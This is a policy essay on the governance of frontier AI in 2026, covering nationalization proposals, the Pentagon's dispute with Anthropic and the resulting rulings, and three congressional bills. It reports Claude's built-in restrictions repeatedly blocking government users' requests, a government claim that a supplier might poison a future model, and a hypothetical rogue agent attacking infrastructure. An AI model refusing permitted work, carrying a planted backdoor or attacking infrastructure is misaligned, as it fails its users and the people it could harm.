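Supporters of nationalization want the public to own all or part of the AI companies. In 2026 the proposals ranged from small shareholdings to confiscation. Altman was suggesting a 5 percent share, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...* (2026). Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes him as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project.

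Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the big AI companies (*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*). The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, explains that he would impose a one-time tax payable in shares, so the government would not have to buy them. The government would receive more than $1 trillion of stock in Anthropic, OpenAI and a new company split off from Google to hold its Gemini models. The public would share the profits from systems trained on everyone's writing, and the government could vote on what the companies do.

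According to the People's Policy Project, public ownership is faster than ordinary regulation because an owner can intervene in a particular decision without waiting years for a new rule. That speed would be valuable if a model turned out to be dangerous the week before its release, but a bad owner could intervene just as quickly.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders object that a government with shares in AI companies has reason to protect their profits. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they suggest that companies might accept losing stock because they expect favorable policies worth more than the stock. Schneier and Sanders prefer taxing the energy that AI companies use and developing public AI. But they don't oppose all public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they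 propose aligning the companies' models to democratic values instead of profits.

Some critics fear that a government owner would interfere too much, and others fear that it would regulate too little. The People's Policy Project sees a contradiction between these fears, but one government could do both. For example, it might ignore a safety problem to protect the company's share price, and still insist that the company build a data center in an important electoral district.

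The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further than Senator Sanders. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave to oligarchs. As evidence he cites a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman unfairly reads this as permission to cause any smaller harm, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make lesser harms legal. But it is reasonable to ask why a company should draft the threshold for its own products.

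In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman added that the owners should get nothing, and that the issue was sovereignty, meaning who has the final say in a country. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier post in his newsletter Forever Wars, he argued that if AI is as vital to national security as its investors say, it is too important to leave in their hands.

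Ackerman's proposed tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president give national security orders priority over a company's other business. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the defense secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. The Act probably does not allow confiscation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggested that Congress restore this power, and that adding justices to the Supreme Court, or threatening to, might overcome the 1952 precedent.

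Ackerman is right that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. But his plan would weaken the courts' power to restrain the president just as the president gained control of AI. A later president could use the same powers for purposes Ackerman would hate.

Some socialists also have doubts about nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned industry unless the public had a democratic say in running it. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) presents AI as a tool for cheapening labor and concentrating power, whoever owns it. People with the same politics will therefore disagree about nationalization if some see the problem as who owns AI and others see it as what AI does to work.

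### The case against government control

Adam Thierer opposes full nationalization, government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that government control would replace experiments by many competing companies with officials' choices, and that companies would focus on pleasing those officials. He also expects that the United States would lose its technological lead and that governments would influence what AI models tell people.

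His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airlines' routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help fix the board, concluded that it protected existing airlines so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. Congress did, and new airlines entered the market, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept regulating safety. The example is therefore good evidence against letting officials choose which companies may compete, but much weaker evidence against safety rules.

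Thierer's warning about speech is harder to answer. He cites Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the war with Iran. An AI model that answers millions of people's questions would be an even more tempting target. But the government does not own those broadcasters, so the example shows that discretionary licensing is dangerous as well as ownership. The order that took Fable offline did not depend on government ownership either. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulations and broad taxes, which give officials less opportunity to single out a critic.

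Thierer and the People's Policy Project draw opposite conclusions from the government's intervention at a steel plant in Illinois. The government used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, to stop the company from closing the plant. The People's Policy Project considered this the most significant thing Trump had done with his new shareholdings, so public ownership seems fairly harmless even under a president its supporters dislike. Thierer worries that a government that overrode a business decision could also override what a chatbot says. Thierer's comparison is more relevant to AI, which can monitor citizens and influence what they believe in ways a steel plant cannot.

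Thierer's preferred alternative, leaving development to the market, depends on many companies continuing to compete. If one of them pulled as far ahead as Cotra fears, the public would be left with a private monopoly that open models could only partly check. His essay does not explain what the government should do if the monopoly's own AI were protecting the army's networks.

The American government is becoming a shareholder in many industries. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counted stakes in 40 companies by November and described them as bids for control without an exit strategy. Without a plan to sell the shares, each administration will leave them to the next. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, suggested that the government could also buy a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

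### The same powers under the next government

A hypothetical government that you support has acquired most of the powers under debate. It licenses frontier models and can use each one months before anyone else. It holds half the voting shares in the largest AI companies. Its agencies use AI to search private messages for planned attacks, but only with a judge's warrant. In its first term it delays a model that could help novices make a deadly virus, gets flaws in hospital software fixed before criminals find them, and sends every household a share of the profits.

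Suppose a government you trust is given power over AI, then loses an election to the party you trust least. Without changing any law, the new government could find safety reasons to delay a license for a company whose model criticizes its leaders. The directors it appoints could ask engineers to revise how the models discuss elections. Officials with early access to the models could look for flaws in the phones that journalists use. As the judges who approve warrants retire, the government would pick their replacements. Bostrom quotes a similar warning that officials might use cameras in people's homes lawfully for years, but that the cameras would be hard to dismantle and "too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

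Some of these powers are much easier to accept than others under either government. A law that makes companies test their models and report the results to the legislature and independent auditors, as well as the president, gives a bad government little to abuse. Licenses are riskier, but clear criteria and a right of appeal would help. Owning half the voting shares would let either government direct the companies with few outside checks, and secret early access would be even worse.

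Denying a government any power over AI would not protect people from its successor, which could pass new laws. But passing them would take time and a public vote, and opponents could resist. Denying governments this power would also leave decisions about AI to company executives, who have successors too and whom the public cannot vote out.

The example assumes that the first government leaves office when it loses an election. But even a government you support might be able to stay in office after losing if it had exclusive use of the most capable models.

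## How governments have dealt with AI so far

In 2026 the American government had no licensing system for frontier models and owned none of the leading developers. It was mainly a customer, and its longest dispute with a developer began over contract terms. That dispute is the best evidence so far of how officials treat an AI company that refuses them, although it involves only one administration.

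### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used emails and sworn statements to reconstruct what followed. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's terms always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person in control.

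In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The department's wording would permit any use that the law did not yet restrict. For example, American agencies already buy phone location records from commercial brokers, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of ordinary people.

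Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

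Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on March 4. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

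They did not reach a deal. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the agency is part of the department that had just called the company a security risk.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, as the laws require, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

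| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | A defense law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Risk it covers** | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
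| **Ruling** | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and struck it down in August. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 was also the wrong law because it is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

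The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage anything was weak. Michael first warned that the company could switch Claude off during a military operation. The government later dropped this argument, since Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on military systems, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Many software suppliers could do the same, but Anthropic differed in that officials no longer trusted it. In his memo, Michael attributed much of that distrust to the company's statements in the press.

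The Pentagon also broke its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who oversees research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters discussed none. Lin still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

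Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given little weight to such refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas took the danger more seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations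 to fail.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws, and neither court has authority over the other. The 2018 law doesn't require an adversary to be involved, which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider orders covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

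The two courts' accounts of the officials' motives are much harder to reconcile, because both concern decisions that the same people made in the same week. Lin found that the officials would not have acted as they did if they had not wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term they considered essential.

Neither case is over. The government said it would appeal Lin's August ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the other case, and the case was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Supporters of a rehearing include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars,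 Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026) thinks it will probably rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

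### A supplier's veto or a punished critic

Hegseth's side has a serious argument. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress passes, and nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, software companies would decide which lawful operations the country could carry out. People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike the next company's, which could forbid the military to help an ally. No commander should have to call a company for an exception during an attack, but according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to do so in real time.

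This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But it does not justify requiring a company that sews uniforms to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement did. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to order this. They also told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

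A narrower designation is easier to defend because it can keep other contractors from building Claude into products they sell to the military, which might happen even if the Pentagon itself stops buying Claude. But Michael's memo did not mention this risk, and Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules might already deal with it. The evidence of punishment therefore seems strong for the sweeping orders of February 27 and weaker for the Pentagon-only ban that the appeals court upheld.

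The case gives mixed evidence about whether courts can restrain officials. Lin blocked the widest orders within a month. But the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the active military conflict, and that designation stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, but a smaller company might have given in. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping its products entirely, which is more than the ruling required.

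The administration was also divided. On September 3, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Departments may therefore differ on whether they trust a particular company.

### Unexplained numbers in a security standard

Officials can also lose trust by failing to explain a harmless decision. In 2000 the United States adopted standard curves for elliptic-curve cryptography, which computers use to sign messages and agree on secret keys. The most widely used of these curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, and some values of b would make the curve easier to break.

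The NSA supplied a number called a seed for each curve and calculated b from it with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backward from a desired result. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that b came from the seed. A designer therefore can't choose b directly, but could still try one seed after another. If the NSA had secretly known how to break one curve in a million, a computer could easily have made the million or so attempts needed to find such a curve, and the published seed would have looked like any other.

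The NSA did not explain where the seeds for its elliptic curves came from. Suspicion grew in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to an NSA backdoor in a different standard, for generating random numbers. Bruce Schneier wrote of the curves that year, "I no longer trust the constants." An NSA employee had recalled making the seeds from a joke phrase, and volunteers tried to guess it. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the phrase.

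On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had worked out where the curves' seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result. A backdoor is now much less plausible, because taking seeds straight from such a generator leaves little room for a long search for a weak curve.

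The NSA could have prevented most of the suspicion by publishing a short note in 2000. Cryptographers instead spent years investigating the seeds, and some developers chose other curves, partly because they distrusted the NSA's and partly because the alternatives were faster and easier to program safely. By the time people asked, the employee's recollection was wrong, so even an honest answer would have misled them. Officials who restrict an AI model should therefore write down their reasons at the time. Reasons that describe a way to attack a network may have to stay secret, but officials can still show them to a judge or a legislative committee and publish them later.

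### What regulators can check

Honest officials can still fail if they lack skilled staff or access to the models. Britain created what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 and gave the project an initial £100 million. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute that became CAISI. By comparison, Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million.

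Both institutes began by relying on companies to give them access to closed models voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release. Testers who depend on a company's cooperation have some reason to avoid offending it, and the company can stop cooperating if it dislikes their findings. The institutes can test open models such as GLM-5.2 without permission, but only after release, when it is too late to withdraw them.

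New officeholders can change what an institute is for. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The British institute put more emphasis on security, and the American one on standards and innovation. Both governments made these changes without a new law, and the testing continued.

The European Union relies more on legislation. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

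The Commission wanted the delay because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Enforcing the rules without those standards could have forced companies to spend money on guesses about what regulators wanted. But with the delay, job applicants would wait longer for protection that legislators had already approved. The delay suggests that regulators may struggle to put a law into practice on time, even when they know the deadline years in advance.

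### The dismissals at OpenAI

The trustworthiness of AI companies, like that of governments, is in doubt. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

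The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public has only the two sides' accounts of the OpenAI dismissals and cannot tell from them who is right, whereas Anthropic got judges to examine the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting it. A company has good reason to protect sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model. But outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may now say less even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly.

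### Whom people trust

Surveys suggest that Americans distrust both governments and companies with AI. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the same people about both. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI. Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans about businesses in May 2025.

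| Survey | What it asked about | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 5,410 US adults | 62% had little or none |
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | The same adults | 59% had little or none |
| Gallup and Bentley, May 2025 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | About 3,000 US adults | 31% had some or a lot |
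| Pew, 2025 | Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively | Over 28,000 adults in 25 countries | 55% trusted it in the median country |

AI experts were not much more confident than the public. Of the 1,013 experts Pew surveyed, 53 percent had little or no confidence in the government and 55 percent had little or none in companies. Trust varied far more between countries. In India, 89 percent trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Greece.

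The wording matters because "effectively" is mainly about competence and "responsibly" is mainly about intentions. None of the questions covered whether courts could restrain officials or whether people would trust the next government with the same powers. All the surveys took place before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Although Americans had low confidence in the government, 58 percent of those in Pew's 2024 survey worried more that it would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

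## How the obstacles interact

Pew's 2024 figures imply that at least a fifth of American adults had little confidence in their government to regulate AI, yet worried more that it would regulate too little than too much. These views are compatible, but they leave people in a difficult position, because a stronger regulator might protect them from AI companies but also become a source of worry itself.

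Competition, distrust of governments and uncertainty about harm are hard to address one at a time, because a remedy for one often changes the others. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations, including the US government, defenders gained a head start. But those few organizations also gained a tool that outsiders could not examine, and governments without access had a new reason to want their own model.

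### A loop of four steps

The obstacles can make one another worse in a loop:

1. Officials who do not know how much harm a model could do turn to secrecy and central control.
2. People outside the small group in control trust it less.
3. Rivals hedge by building their own models, in case that group cuts them off or uses its models against them.
4. Developers in a closer race spend less time finding out what their models can do, so officials know even less about the next ones.

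There is good evidence that a dangerous capability leads officials to seek control. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the Trump administration after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. Two months after the announcement, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October the White House had a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. But uncertainty does not always lead to secrecy. Britain's cyber agency responded to the same models largely with public advice about patching.

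The evidence that government control causes distrust comes from a few cases. The June order, which the government did not publish, cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The NSA's unexplained seeds made cryptographers suspicious for years. In both cases officials gave outsiders little explanation, which may have caused more distrust than the control itself. By contrast, passengers probably trust airliners more because a government agency certifies them.

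Hedging is easiest to see in computer chips. In 2026, China bought few of the American chips it could get with a license while it built up its own industry. But it had set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the American export controls, so the controls reinforced an existing plan. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings on AI have moved from safety toward sovereignty, investment and adoption. This shift is consistent with hedging, but governments that only wanted jobs and growth might have done the same.

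Some hedges do not speed up the race. A European hospital that fears another sudden cutoff can download Kimi and run it on rented machines. This makes the hospital less dependent on Washington without adding a new developer to the competition.

The claim that faster building leaves less time to learn rests mainly on mathematical models of racing. Events give it some support, since British officials took about two months to report the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. If developers replace their models every few months, the evidence about one model may arrive just as the next comes out. On the other hand, OpenAI says it paused work on its top models in September despite the competition, and better models can help people test other models. The loop closes only if a foreign government's hedging makes an American company test less, which is still conjecture.

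### Whether the loop grows or fades

Even if all four steps are real, the loop need not grow without limit. Suppose each step passes on 80 percent of any change. One extra unit of uncertainty then comes back as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41 units, after one round. The next round adds 0.17, and the total, including the original unit, settles at 1 / (1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 units, which makes the original problem 70 percent worse. If each step instead enlarged the change by 10 percent, 1.46 units would come back after the first round and every later round would be bigger.

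These figures are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the real ones. But they show that the strengths of the steps multiply, so weakening any one step helps everywhere. If just one 80 percent step fell to 40 percent, the total would fall from 1.7 units to about 1.3. Governments could start with whichever step is easiest to weaken, for example by publishing the reasons for an order.

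### Five policies compared

| Policy | Uncertainty about harm | Competition | Distrust of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before release** | Eases | Eases at home, may worsen abroad | Worsens |
| **One national project** | Mixed | Eases at home, worsens abroad | Worsens most |
| **Open release** | Mixed | Mixed | Eases |
| **Agreement between companies** | Eases a little | Eases among members only | Mixed |
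| **International limit** | Eases | Eases most, if states can check it | Worsens |

Requiring government approval for every model ensures that each one is tested and stops companies from getting ahead of domestic rivals by skipping the tests. But foreign developers do not have to wait for approval, and a domestic company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. Approval also increases distrust of government, because an official could delay a company for political reasons and claim to be acting out of caution.

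A single national project could bring the best testers together and make theft harder, but its secrecy would exclude outsiders who might notice what the staff had missed. It would end the race between domestic companies, though other countries would probably see it as a weapons program. In CFR's interview *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby points out that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. This is only a weak reason for other states to fear falling behind, since the monopoly lasted four more years without another attack.

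A project run by a single contractor might weaken the government. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that if one AI provider became too big to fail, its monopoly could erode the government's power to protect national security. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* describes a milder dependence that already exists, because American strategy relies on a few private firms.

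Open release lets outsiders study a model, so people learn sooner what it can do, but nobody can tell who is using it. It makes being first less valuable because followers can build on the leader's work. It also narrows the gap between competitors, which can make them less careful. CNAS expects a decentralized market to make both access and safety practices harder to coordinate. Open release also gives people who distrust governments a model that officials cannot take away.

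An agreement between companies allows more time to study models but does not itself produce any knowledge about them. Developers outside the agreement, including Chinese ones, can use that time to catch up. The agreement's effect on distrust is mixed because it gives officials no new power but leaves decisions with executives, whom many people trust no more than officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that companies could not be trusted to set the rules protecting public safety.

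An international limit is the only one of the five that would also slow foreign rivals. But each government would need enough power at home to make its own developers comply. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, outlines a bill that shows how much power that could be. The bill would seek international agreements against superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to enforce a ban at home, with up to 20 years in prison for violators and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, and the agency would have wide discretion in deciding which models met it.

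### Three bills before Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main power | Who tests the models | What officials must know |
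|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Block a dangerous model | Independent verification organizations | Whether the verifiers are competent and honest |
| **MONITOR Act** (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Refuse the approval a developer needs to release an advanced model | Independent verification organizations | Whether a model will be dangerous after release |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | What unreleased models can do, and how fast is too fast |

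Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have required model cards (public descriptions of each model), independent audits and incident reports, among other things (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

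The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that supports independent verifiers, argued for this general approach when he endorsed an earlier version. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. But developers might choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Freedman wants verifiers to be held accountable for real-world outcomes. That should work for common failures, but a verifier could be careless about the risk of a rare disaster for years before anyone noticed.

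Neither FRONTIER nor the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, removes officials' uncertainty about which models are dangerous, but the bills make different mistakes more likely. Under FRONTIER, a developer can release a model unless the government steps in, so regulators who are unsure will tend to let dangerous models through. MONITOR requires the developer to wait for approval, which means unsure regulators will tend to hold back harmless models.

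Staffing matters for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a similar approval requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the federal testing center, has the capacity to test models. With too few skilled staff, the center would have to approve models it had barely examined or leave them waiting for review. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

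Foreign competitors could benefit if American models had to wait for approval. Moonshot's latest Kimi came out about two months behind the best public American models. If approval took two months and Moonshot kept up its pace, it could release an open model of similar ability at about the same time as the approved American one. The American developer would still have better models in private, but its customers would have less reason to wait for them. But Chinese developers who train on American models' answers would lose some of this advantage, because they would also have to wait for new models to copy.

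Hashim and his coauthors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with formal support from both parties, though just one Republican has signed on. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use would close a real gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic found the December weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models, and a company can also use such a model to speed up its own research.

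The draft would let CAISI limit the growth of a model's capabilities, or of the inputs used to develop it, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. To use this power well, CAISI would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing about how to measure capability that same week. Chips are easier to count, but a limit on them would restrain capabilities less as training methods improve.

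Another problem is that the draft would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so at that pace it would release three more models before then. The secretary could stop a model long before there were evaluators and standards for judging whether stopping it made sense. Officials were in much the same position in June, when they had broad power over Anthropic's models but little time to judge the danger.

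The sponsors anticipate some of the risk that the emergency power will be abused. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and describes the power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Making the power expire quickly unless a court renews it would limit abuse further.

China might treat an American growth limit as a chance to catch up, or as evidence that Washington would accept a limit on both countries. The draft could help with a joint limit because the United States would already have evaluators inside its companies, though Beijing would be unlikely to trust their findings. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but this would affect American companies more, because an American victim could collect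 damages from OpenAI far more easily than from Z.ai.

Officials would still have some power over AI releases if all three bills were rejected. According to Hashim and his coauthors, MONITOR would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already handles releases, and the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A statute could at least make the criteria public and let companies appeal, but it could also restrain officials too much. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's leaked draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it was already. People who distrust officials more than they distrust Anthropic might consider that restraint a safeguard.

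### The trilemma of national, economic and societal security

Sebastian Elbaum and Mallaby argue in "The AI Trilemma" (*Foreign Affairs*, February 13, 2026) that governments cannot simultaneously maximize national security, economic security and societal security, meaning protection from the harm AI may do to society. They say that attempts to do so have produced a sprawling and confused agenda. They would drop restrictions that cannot work and adopt a tax on risk, public funding for safety research and a national data repository.

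Their account of competition fits the loop well. The AI boom accounts for much of America's economic growth, so slowing it would be expensive. Strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek's also discouraged the US government from hindering its own companies.

Saying that three goals can't all be maximized is a much weaker claim than saying that one must be given up. In economists' strict trilemma, a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its borders and its own choice of interest rates, but not all three. The AI version describes trade-offs, and the goals don't always conflict. For example, preventing a cyberattack that would close hospitals and ports serves all three kinds of security.

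The politics have also moved faster than Elbaum and Mallaby expected. In their February essay, they wrote that calls for coordinated governance had become rare and that neither government nor business leaders still thought regulation likely. They expected the need for it to become obvious eventually, perhaps after a disaster such as a rogue AI agent attacking critical infrastructure. By December, although no disaster on that scale had occurred, company heads had asked for a slowdown and Congress had three bills to consider.

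A proposed tax on risk could ease competition by making careless development more expensive, and setting it by a general formula would give officials fewer chances to punish a particular company. But someone would still have to estimate the risk to tax it.

### Measures that ease several obstacles

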